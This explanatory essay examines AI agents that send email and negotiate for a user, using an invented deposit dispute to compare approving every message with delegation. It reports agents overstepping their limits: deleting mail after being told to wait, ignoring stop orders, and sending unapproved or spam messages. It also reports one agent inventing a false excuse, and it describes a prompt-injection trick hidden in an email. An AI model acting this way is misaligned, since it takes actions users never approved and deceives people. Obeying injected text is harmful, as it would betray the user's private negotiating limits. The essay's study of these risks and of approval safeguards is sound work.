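# AI agents that send email and negotiate for a person: approving every message or letting the agent act

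## How an AI agent sends email for a person, and where that person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do a task its user has given it. An email agent has tools for reading and sending messages. It writes in the user's name and from the user's address, so recipients can't reliably tell that a model wrote the message. People have used language models to draft email for some years, but letting them send it is newer. Anthropic's assistant Claude could help manage a Gmail inbox but could not send email from it until August 2026, a gap that 9to5Google called "a notable omission". Google Workspace users disagreed about the change, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. In November, Google opened its own standard channel between outside agents and Gmail. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations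 in control* (2026) lists "built-in user confirmations" among the safeguards.

How often the user should confirm is unsettled. The question matters most in a dispute or negotiation, where the counterparty (the person, company or other agent on the other side) has reasons to read each line closely and may quote it weeks later.

### The withheld deposit

In an invented case, a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the 1,200-dollar deposit. The tenant connects an AI agent to their mailbox and asks it to get the money back. Over six weeks, the agent sends the landlord 40 messages. Thirty-four are routine messages that acknowledge a reply, follow up when the landlord hasn't answered, or resend the lease and move-out photographs. The other six are consequential because each changes what the landlord can expect from the tenant or hold against the tenant.

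| Week | Kind of message | What the agent tells the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deadline | The full 1,200 dollars is due within 14 days |
| 2 | Admission | The tenant did leave a stain on the bedroom carpet |
| 3 | Threat of legal action | The tenant will file in small claims court |
| 4 | Offer | The tenant would settle for 1,100 dollars |
| 5 | Concession | The tenant would settle for 1,000 dollars |
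| 6 | Acceptance | The tenant agrees to the landlord's figure of 950 dollars |

A careful tenant would settle some things before the first message goes out, most importantly their reservation price, which is the worst deal they would still prefer to no deal. Suppose the tenant's is $900, because below that a court claim looks like the better option. The landlord also has a reservation price, the most they would pay to end the dispute, and the two can settle if it is above $900. Each side has good reason to keep its figure private, since a landlord who learns that the tenant would take $900 has little reason to offer $950.

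The reservation price is one part of a mandate, the set of limits that a user fixes before a negotiation. A mandate can also forbid certain moves, such as threatening to leave a bad review, and name a point at which the agent must stop and consult the user, such as the first letter from the landlord's lawyer. The authorization scope is broader than the mandate and includes every action that the user has allowed, explicitly or by clear implication. A tenant who tells the agent to ask for the deposit back has clearly allowed it to send the landlord a copy of the lease. It is much less clear whether the agent may admit to the carpet stain, and the tenant may never have thought about it.

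### One message from the inbox to the landlord

In week 5 the landlord writes that 800 dollars is the limit. The software that runs the agent fetches this email and adds its text to the model's context, which also holds the tenant's instructions, the earlier emails and the results of the model's previous actions. The context is everything the model has to work from at that moment. At this step the tenant can intervene only by cutting off the agent's access to the whole mailbox, either by disconnecting it or by switching off the tool that reads it.

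The landlord can try to manipulate the agent by email. The model receives both its user's instructions and incoming emails as text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an order from its user. Text planted in a message or on a web page to cause this mistake is called a prompt injection. The landlord could use white type under the signature to tell any AI assistant to state the lowest sum its user would accept. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same trick with hidden text in a document. Most people who send email have no motive to try this, but someone in a dispute with the user over money does.

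Next the model drafts a reply that comes down from 1,100 dollars to 1,000, which the agent can save in the drafts folder. In a draft-only setting, the agent's part ends here. The tenant opens the draft, edits it if needed, and sends it by hand. This is the safest place for an inattentive user to step in, because a draft that nobody looks at is not sent.

An agent with a send tool goes further, because the model calls the tool by writing a short structured request. Glama's *send_gmail_message*, an entry in a directory of agent tools, describes a tool that takes a recipient, a subject and a body and returns the ID of the sent message. Ordinary software still has to carry out the model's request before the email is sent.

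An approval gate goes in that gap and holds the action until a person, or a rule or second model standing in for a person, lets it through. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default waits for the user's approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, Claude can send the message without asking unless an automated check flags it as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that this check "can miss risky actions". A user who wants to decide each time can switch to manual approval, or set the send tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. In company accounts, the account owner decides whether members may let Claude take these actions without asking.

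Google offers developers a gate that involves no person at all. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reports on a judge model that can stop a call before it runs. Faisal adds that the judge compares the call with the company's written rules and with the user's original request, and that the call must pass on both counts. (How such gates work inside is a subject of its own.)

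If the message passes the gate, the mail provider then checks whether the software has send permission, the technical right to send from this account. If it does, the provider sends the message, the tool reports success, and the model goes on to its next step.

### Stopping the agent altogether

A user can also try to stop the agent entirely if it goes wrong. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026) describes on his blog a screenshot in which Yue asks at 6:00 pm what is going on and then sends three orders to stop, the last at 6:03, while the agent keeps issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

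Yue's explanation was context compaction. When a conversation outgrows what a model can hold, the surrounding software automatically summarises the older text, and the summary can leave things out. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as Yue's own diagnosis. Yue's agent was deleting mail rather than sending it, but an agent handling the deposit case would have the same weakness. Forty short emails would probably not fill a current model's context, but a search through years of the tenant's mail for the lease and the inspection report might, and the summary could then drop a line from week 1 such as "never go below 900".

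Yue's instruction existed only as text in the context, and a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer there. An approval gate in the surrounding software works whether or not the model still has the instruction. A user who types "Ask me before you send" into a chat window may believe they have set up such a gate, but they have only asked the model to check with them.

### The rights to read, draft and send

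The mail provider's check is stricter than anything in the model's instructions. When the tenant connects an agent, a consent screen lists the rights the software wants, and the provider issues a token, a kind of digital key, that carries the rights the tenant grants. According to Nylas, a company that sells email connections to developers, the provider rejects any request outside those rights, so software with a read-only token can't send "even if your code tries". An agent with such a token could follow the whole dispute and advise on it, but no injection or lost instruction could make it write to the landlord from that account.

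Google has separate permissions for reading Gmail messages and for sending them, but the permission that covers drafts also covers sending. Its description is "Manage drafts and send emails". None of the permissions on Google's list allows an outside program only to write drafts. Microsoft separates drafting from sending. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation of a commercial Outlook connection, describes software that requests permission to read and create messages but not to send them, because sending is meant to be "a deliberate user action in Outlook".

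So draft-only means different things in the two mailboxes. In Outlook, Microsoft's servers would block the agent from sending. In Gmail, the token would usually permit sending, so the user relies on whoever built the agent's tools to have left out the send tool. Google has left it out of the public tools on its new Gmail server. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that agents on this server can search mail, read threads and create drafts, but only partners can use the tools for sending, replying and forwarding. Smith notes that Claude offers all three of those actions. From February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to use its Workspace servers, which would leave small developers' agents able to draft email but not send it.

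Smith also points out that the public server has no tool for editing an existing draft. If the tenant asks for $1,050 instead of $1,000, the agent has to write a second draft and leave the first in the folder. The two are nearly identical, so the tenant could send the wrong one, even under a setting that leaves every decision to a person.

A technical right is also much wider than an authorization scope, although Google's documentation uses "authorization scope" to mean a technical right. Permission to send from Gmail covers any message to anybody. The tenant has allowed only messages to one landlord about one deposit, but the token doesn't record that limit.

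When Google vets outside software, it classes permission to send email as "sensitive" and permission to read it as "restricted", the stricter of the two categories. A program that can only read a mailbox therefore faces heavier checks than one that can only send from it. This makes sense if the danger is a leak of private mail, but a tenant in the middle of a negotiation may well worry more about what the agent sends.

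### Why a sent email stays sent

Once an email is sent, the user has almost no way to get it back. Gmail can hold a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after the user presses send, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the user cannot recall it, according to *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the University of Michigan's guide for its Gmail users.

Outlook's recall command works only if the sender and recipient both have work or school accounts in the same organization and the recipient hasn't opened the message. A tenant and a landlord will hardly ever have accounts in the same organization. For personal accounts, Microsoft offers only a delay of up to 30 seconds before sending, and describes a sent message as "gone from your email server and out of your control".

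The delay helps a person who notices a typo just after pressing the button. But the undo prompt appears on the sender's screen for only a few seconds, and a tenant whose agent answers the landlord at two in the morning will not be there to see it. After that, the tenant can only send another email. A follow-up can withdraw the offer of 1,100 dollars, but the landlord will still know that the tenant was willing to come down and that the carpet is stained. If the agent accepted an offer, the acceptance may already have formed a binding contract, depending on local law. In practice, then, the approval gate is the tenant's last chance to stop a message.

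### What the tenant has to choose between

If the tenant puts a gate on every message, the agent interrupts them 40 times in 42 days, and 34 of those messages usually need no correction. Replies also wait until the tenant checks their phone. People who approve many similar requests tend to pay less attention over time, which is known as approval fatigue. By week 5, the tenant may approve a message that gives away 100 dollars as quickly as the reminder before it. The gate's value therefore depends on the tenant's catch rate, the share of bad messages that a reviewer stops or corrects. If two of the 40 messages are bad and the tenant stops one, the catch rate is 50 percent, even though the tenant answered every approval request.

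With no gate, the tenant saves nearly all of that effort, but the agent sends the six consequential messages without the tenant seeing them. The agent might go below 900 dollars or reveal that figure to the landlord. It might escalate, meaning that it answers a move that wasn't hostile with a threat, an accusation or an appeal to rights or power. For example, the landlord might ask for another week to find the cleaning receipt, and the agent might reply by threatening to go to small claims court. The agent might also drift, meaning that its tone, demands or concessions change gradually over a long exchange without the user asking for it. Drift is hard to see in any single message because each one differs only slightly from the last. Finally, the tenant might feel delegation regret, which is regret that the agent acted alone, even where its work was good. A tenant who gets 950 dollars back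 may still mind that the agent admitted to the stain without asking.

There are three main positions on what the tenant should do. The first is to approve every message before it reaches the landlord, since the tenant must live with the consequences. The second is to let the agent send messages under a mandate the tenant sets at the start, and to accept that some will differ from what the tenant would have written. The third is to have the agent send reminders and acknowledgements on its own but ask the tenant before sending offers, threats and admissions. This works only if the software can tell these kinds of messages apart before sending them.

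## The case for approving every message

A tenant who approves every message lets the agent search and write drafts but decides whether each one is sent. Supporters of this rule can grant that all 40 emails to the landlord would be polite, accurate and better phrased than the tenant's own, and still hold that the tenant should approve each one.

Supporters of approving every message start from the fact that the tenant can't take back a sent email. The landlord can show it to a lawyer or a judge, and will reasonably read it as the tenant's own words. A poor search of the mailbox wastes a few minutes of the tenant's time, but a poor email changes what the landlord knows and expects.

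The agent also works only from the text it can read, and the tenant knows things that nobody has written down. A former neighbour may have mentioned that the landlord re-let the flat the same week at a higher rent, or the tenant may have a new job abroad and would now take $900 to settle by Friday. Either fact could make a well-written email the wrong one to send. An agent that wrote better would make the same mistake, because the missing fact isn't in the mailbox. Showing the tenant the draft is an easy way to get it.

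One reason to approve every message, and not just the important ones, is that a message's importance often becomes clear only on reading it. When the landlord asks for the move-out photographs, the agent attaches them with a friendly line about the carpet stain "we discussed". This message is classed as a resent document, one of the 34 routine messages, but it contains the admission from week 2. The argument is weaker if software can spot such a line as reliably as the tenant can, but a tenant who reads everything doesn't have to rely on the software.

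### Twenty students and one email to a professor

A Virginia Tech study provides direct evidence that users want the final say on email. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They worked on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account.

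The students asked the agent to find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed papers, write and send an email asking a professor for clarification, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and work out which version of an assignment was final and whether anything was missing. After each task they rated the agent on seven five-point scales. The three most relevant here measured how well the agent had done, how much the student trusted it, and how much the student wanted it to ask before acting.

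| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check the final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

People wanted the least control over the assignment check (last column), even though the researchers had designed it as the task with the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work. They wanted the most control over the email, which the researchers classed as a moderate-stakes task. Its score of 4.65 was significantly higher than that of every other task. Trust in the agent was lowest for the email, significantly lower than for every task except the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the difference to the email reaching another person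 and being impossible to unsend. With the assignment, the student could still check the agent's answer before handing anything in.

In written comments, all 20 students named sending without asking as the risk in the email task, and 18 wanted a preview, although the task was to have the email sent. One student's comment illustrates the point about unwritten knowledge. The student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought a guardrail should have held it back, because they might have wanted to "include or exclude some particular context".

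The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. It differs from the loss of trust that follows a machine's mistake, and from what aviation researchers call automation surprise, in which pilots can't tell why the cockpit systems did something, even if it was correct. The students were not disappointed or confused by the work, so neither better drafts nor better explanations afterwards would remove their regret. Eight students had a milder form of the same reaction in the schedule task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

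These results only partly support approving every message. Each student sent one email, so nobody knows how they would have felt about the thirtieth reminder to a landlord. In the closing survey they agreed strongly (4.60 out of 5) that they preferred to approve "important actions", but many people would not count a reminder as one. Among the 64 students who answered the screening survey, only 5 percent wanted full manual control and 6 percent full delegation, while 42 percent were comfortable sharing control with the system. Pochampally and colleagues recommend settings by type of action, such as always asking before an email and never before a file search. That rule would require approval for all 40 of the tenant's messages, but the researchers treated email as a single category and did not test finer distinctions.

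The email and the assignment check are also hard to compare directly because, as the researchers acknowledge, they differ in several ways at once: whether the result could be undone, who would see it, what kind of action it was, and what social consequences it had. The agent only gave advice about the assignment and never handed it in, so the result mostly reflects the difference between acting and advising. It doesn't show whether people would want even more control over a high-stakes action than over a minor one. The email also got the lowest success score of the five tasks, so part of the distrust may be dissatisfaction with the draft.

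Other limits come from the set-up. Every student did the tasks in the same order. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent email without showing it first, so the students were partly reacting to one product's design. The comment form asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which pushed everyone to name something, though not the same thing. The researchers expect stronger reactions with real accounts, because their students objected even though they knew the email went only to a test address. That is plausible, but it is just as plausible that the regret fades as people get used to an agent, which the researchers list as a question for later work. The answer matters for the tenant, who is no longer a beginner by week 5.

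### Messages that users did not intend

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly users' own accounts. The closest match to the Virginia Tech result is an August 2026 public post by Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, who was testing Instinct, an invite-only assistant that connects to a user's email, calendar and messages. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes Stanton as writing that the assistant "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". Stanton disconnected the email account and wrote that "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero."

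Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last revised that same month, describes an "autonomous personal assistant" whose work may include "engaging third parties on your behalf". A user who reads this learns that the assistant may contact other people, but not whom it will write to or what it will write, both of which Stanton had expected to decide.

Stanton's case is unusually useful to the argument for approving every message because the email was harmless. Software that asks only about risky messages would probably have sent it without asking, whereas a requirement to approve every message would have stopped it. But the email's harmlessness also meant that the only loss Stanton described was a loss of trust. The case will therefore persuade people who think acting without permission is wrong in itself, but not those who count only bad outcomes.

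In January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a daily news digest, then gave it access to iMessage. By Boyd's account, in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Requiring approval for each message would have stopped this at the first one. A cap of ten messages an hour or a short list of permitted recipients would also have limited the damage, so the case supports having some hard limit but only weakly supports approving every message.

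On September 20, 2026, Katie Miller posted screenshots on X, taken from a Reddit discussion, in which ChatGPT appears to have searched a user's connected Gmail account and emailed the FBI without being asked. The post drew more than 8.2 million views, which makes this the most widely seen story of its kind, but it is also the least certain. *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that no independent evidence confirmed that the message was sent. The story shows what people fear from a connected mailbox, but it is not evidence of how often such things happen.

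Its headline mentions a promise of no more unauthorised actions, and OpenClaw made a similar promise after deleting Yue's mail. The agent wrote that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then act. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes it as saying, "It won't happen again." But a saved rule is only more text for the model to follow, so it can't replace an approval step enforced by the software.

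Yue's case also suggests that it is risky to approve every message for the first week or two and then stop. On X, Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success on the test inbox. In the deposit case, the early messages are also the easy ones, so a tenant who had checked ten polite reminders would have learned very little about how the agent handles a landlord's final offer.

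### Who answers for what the agent sends

The tenant will probably be legally responsible for the agent's emails even if they haven't read them, which is a reason to read each one before the agent sends it. The details depend on local law. In common-law countries, courts generally ask what the other side could reasonably take a message to mean, and an email from the tenant's own address that accepts $950 looks like an acceptance.

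The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person. A deal can therefore be binding even if nobody approved it. If the tenant does approve the email, it is the tenant's own act, and nobody needs to determine the software's legal status.

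Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, supports a similar conclusion. A deal made by an employee binds the employer if the employer authorized it, or if the employer's own conduct led the other side to believe the employee had that authority. Software isn't a legal person and can't be an agent in this sense, but a court could reason by analogy. The tenant has given the AI agent an address that makes its emails look exactly like the tenant's, and the landlord can't see a private instruction never to go below $900.

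Lawyers most often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline liable, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The ruling comes from a small-claims body and concerns a company that misinformed a customer, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen to a tenant whose agent concedes too much.

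The maker of the software may sometimes share the responsibility. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite *Mobley v. Workday* in *Law at the Speed of AI*. In that case, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as the agent of the employers who used them. The ruling did not decide the claim, and a claim against the supplier does not release the customer from responsibility.

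Prior approval hardly affects the landlord's position, but it does affect what the tenant can say about their own conduct. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, anyone deploying an agent now knows or ought to know about this kind of harm. On their reading of negligence law, a deployer can't argue in its defence that the particular mistake was unpredictable, because unpredictability is part of the known risk. They conclude that a responsible director or public official could not authorise such an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority.

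Blycha and colleagues are writing about organisations whose agents act at scale. A deposit dispute can do far less damage, but the precaution is also far smaller, since the tenant only has to read a short email. The harder problem for requiring approval of every message is that Blycha and colleagues ask for limits and a way to withdraw authority, which a strict mandate and an off switch might provide without it. They are also promoting their own registry, which would tie each AI system to a legal person, so they have reason to stress how poorly existing law copes. Their main complaint is that technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. That is a serious problem when several companies' agents deal with one another, but if an agent writes from one tenant's mailbox, the landlord would almost certainly bring any claim against the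 tenant.

Approving a message can worsen the tenant's legal position. Suppose the agent falsely writes that the tenant had the carpet professionally cleaned. Fraud generally depends on what a person knew or was reckless about, and a tenant who read and approved that sentence will find it harder to plead ignorance than one who never saw it. Supporters of approval can accept this, since they argue that the person who has to answer for a message should decide whether to send it.

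### What the tenant still delegates

The main objection is that if the tenant has to read every message, the agent may save them little work. The usual answer is that reading a draft takes less effort than writing one. The agent also still does the work that comes before the draft, such as watching the inbox, finding the lease and remembering that the landlord promised an answer by Tuesday. The students at Virginia Tech agreed that OpenClaw could save them time (4.30 out of 5), but they were rating an agent that sent email without waiting for their approval, so their rating doesn't show how much time they would save if they had to approve every message.

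The deposit case allows a rough test. Suppose the tenant needs 4 minutes to write a routine email, including finding the attachment, and 20 minutes to write a consequential one. Suppose also that reading a draft takes half a minute if it is routine and 5 minutes if it is consequential, and that each approval request takes another 2 minutes because the tenant has to stop what they are doing and recall where the dispute stands.

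| Messages | Writing them all | Approving them all | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 routine | 136 minutes | 85 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 6 consequential | 120 minutes | 42 minutes | 78 minutes |
| All 40 | 256 minutes | 127 minutes | 129 minutes |

These figures support the answer, since the tenant saves about half the time and still decides on every message. But the saving varies widely between messages. Approving a consequential draft saves 13 minutes, and would still save some time if the tenant spent a quarter of an hour thinking it over. Approving a routine draft saves a minute and a half, so the tenant saves nothing if they spend another minute and a half opening the attachments to check that the right photographs are going out.

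Interruptions account for most of the time spent on routine approvals, and the tenant can reduce them by handling requests in batches. If the 40 drafts fall on 20 evenings and the tenant clears each evening's drafts in one sitting, the interruptions take 40 minutes instead of 80, and the total drops to 87 minutes. The landlord may then wait a day for each reply. That delay rarely matters in a dispute with a 14-day deadline, but it would matter if the landlord made a $950 offer that expired at five o'clock.

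Checking every message takes the tenant 127 minutes more than letting the agent send everything itself. At $25 an hour, that time is worth about $53. If the agent were certain to give away $100 that the tenant would have kept, checking would be worth the time as long as the tenant caught the mistake a little more than half the time. If the agent made such a mistake in only one dispute out of four, the expected loss would be $25, less than the value of the time spent checking, even if the tenant caught every error. The financial case for approving every message therefore depends on how often agents overstep and how closely people still read after dozens of similar requests.

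A supporter of approval would object that the calculation leaves out what bothered the students, who complained even though they rated the email as a fair piece of work and had lost no money by it. If the tenant would mind learning from the landlord that the agent had admitted to the stain on their behalf, the calculation should include that too. Only the tenant can say how many minutes they would spend reading messages to avoid it.

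## The case for letting the agent send on its own

A tenant who takes this view writes the mandate in week 1. After that the agent sends all 40 messages, and the tenant reads the correspondence only if they want to. Supporters of full delegation expect one or two bad messages, but they judge the agent over the whole dispute. They compare it with a real tenant, who would also have approved some bad messages while busy, cross or mistaken.

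People already let others, such as lawyers, negotiate for them without approving every letter. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must leave the decision to settle to the client, but the client can authorise the lawyer in advance to accept or reject particular offers. An AI agent lacks a lawyer's training and insurance and has no licence to lose, so the case for delegating to one depends on how well agents bargain.

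### What the tenant gains by staying away

Delegation saves the most time when the user is away. An agent that waits for approval can make progress only while its user is available to give it, and AI companies have started to sell agents that can work without it. In October 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Duet, an agent that can keep working while its user is away (Quasim, 2026, *Anthropic’s new AI agent Claude Duet can work while users are away*). It is still a research preview, and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that paying subscribers have to join a waitlist. In the deposit case, letting the agent work alone would save the tenant the 127 minutes that approving every message takes.

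Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes one response to approval fatigue, the Plan Mode in the company's coding agent. The user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before the agent does anything, and can still step in later. Anthropic finds that users most want to judge the strategy rather than each step. But Anthropic sells agents and benefits if people use them more freely, and the students at Virginia Tech wanted a say over one particular email. Still, giving an agent a mandate before a negotiation is roughly like approving its plan before a coding task.

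Slow replies can also cost money, and bargaining theory gives an idea of how much. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to both the later it comes. A side that rejects an offer must wait until its own counteroffer is ready, so a slow side loses more by rejecting and has to accept less. If both sides are equally patient and the cost of a day's delay is small, the tenant's share of the gains from a deal is approximately

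landlord's reply time ÷ (tenant's reply time + landlord's reply time).

Suppose the landlord would pay up to $1,000, so a deal creates $100 of gains above the tenant's $900. If both sides reply within 8 hours, they split the gains equally and settle at $950. If approval raises the tenant's reply time to 24 hours, the tenant's share of the gains falls to 8/32, or a quarter, and they settle at $925.

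The model assumes that each side knows how much delay hurts the other, but in real disputes, few landlords think about a tenant's reply time this way. The landlord also holds the money and loses little by waiting, so a fast agent can't remove the tenant's main disadvantage. Speed matters more when an offer expires or somebody else could take the deal, as when buying a used car.

Requiring approval also returns the decision to a person who may be too tired or upset to make it well. If the landlord's email about an 800-dollar limit arrives after a bad day at work, the tenant might send an insult. They might also accept the 800 dollars just to end the dispute, even though it is below the lowest amount they had meant to accept. A mandate written calmly protects the tenant from both reactions. The tenant is also probably arguing over a deposit for the first or second time, while the landlord may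 do it every year. These claims are plausible, but the main experiments on delegation used calm volunteers or simulated users, so they don't show how much a tired or angry user would gain from letting the agent negotiate.

### Sixty-nine employees who did not sign off

The best-known trial of full delegation with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company ran a one-week classified market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

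The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel. They could not consult their users during the bargaining or ask them to confirm a deal. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items, and the employees met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals close to 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

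These figures show that agents can close many ordinary deals without supervision and leave people content. However, the participants were volunteers employed by the company that makes the agent, and 17 of the 69 did not finish the survey. A fairness score near the midpoint means that a deal favoured neither side, so the user may still have missed a better price.

Anthropic tested the price question separately, without telling the participants. It ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. One seller sold the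 same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for deals by Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

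This result supports both sides. A tenant who leaves everything to a weak agent may lose money and never find out. But participants who saw the finished deals side by side couldn't tell which agent had done worse, so a tenant who sees one draft at a time may not notice poor performance either. Paying for a better model could help that tenant more than reading every message.

The bargaining style the user asked for made less difference. Some participants asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on whether items sold, on sale prices or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, which accounted for almost all of the difference. Participants chose their own style, so this was not a controlled test. Still, it suggests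 that a tenant who wants a firm agent should give it a high opening figure and not just tell it to be tough.

Some of the mistakes were funny because little depended on them. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had been slow to reply because it was busy moving into a new home. Claude had made this up, and a similar invention in a deposit dispute could be a false statement about who cleaned the carpet. In the footnotes, Anthropic calls such inventions a risk for any real system without further safeguards, and says that having agents act without consulting their users does not reflect how it thinks they should be deployed.

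### What a five-minute briefing leaves out

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, looked at how well an agent knows what its user wants. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the agent's. The rankings put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but random guessing would have got half of the pairs right.

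Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. A longer briefing at the start could fix part of this problem. A deposit dispute is easier because the agent doesn't need to learn the tenant's taste to know that $1,000 is better than $950. But the tenant's plans may change in week 4, and an agent that never asks won't find out.

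Re-running the markets dozens of times confirmed that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be tough still had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Some more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every participant would get one. That is polite among colleagues, and many users would have agreed to it. In the deposit case, though, an agent that gave up $50 to keep the landlord happy would be spending the tenant's money on a goal the tenant never set.

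### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Unlike the two markets, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared delegation with approval, in an experiment with 243 people recruited online. They played in groups of three and traded coloured chips that had a different private value for each player. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players received part of their gains as a bonus.

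Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser proposed a move that the player could accept, edit or ignore, much as a tenant would treat a draft. The coach commented on a move the player had already planned. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn and act alone.

| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in group gains |
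|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

Earlier groups that had no AI made 53.7 percent of the largest possible gain, and the last column gives the change from that figure in percentage points. The remaining 21 percent of players wanted no help. People liked the adviser best, but only access to the delegate significantly raised group earnings (p = 0.033), and that effect was no longer significant after a correction for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). The evidence that individual players gained was weaker still.

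Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. They say players replaced the model's bold trades with cautious ones, often one chip for one chip, which felt fair but missed possible gains. When players with an adviser edited its offer, about half of the edits made the trade smaller. Players with a coach kept their original decision to accept or decline 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

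This is the key finding for supporters of full delegation because it implies that the approval step itself destroys value, but the study's other numbers make that hard to accept. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged seven times out of ten. Other players accepted 158 of the AI-assisted offers in adviser games and 160 in delegate games, with similar average joint gains of 3.20 and 3.29. The gap was larger for offers that people wrote alone, which produced 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The researchers think the delegates' offers improved the whole market, but concede that the better bargainers may have chosen to bargain without the AI in delegate games. Neither explanation shows that people made good drafts worse by reviewing them.

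The time limit also put review at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds per turn and spent more than ten of them waiting for the model, so they had much less time to read and edit its advice than a tenant, who can usually take an evening.

The experiment also measured mainly joint gain, which differs from what a tenant wants. Chips can be worth more to one player than to another, so a good trade makes both better off. In a dispute over a sum of money, each extra dollar for the tenant comes from the landlord. The only joint gain is a settlement that spares both a court case, and a skilled delegate would help there mostly by keeping the talks from breaking down.

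Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window rather than delegation without any check. The agent's message waits in a queue and goes out unless the user objects in time. This lets the agent keep working while the user is away, but Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefit shrinks if users feel they must check every queued message.

### Whether users do better by taking part

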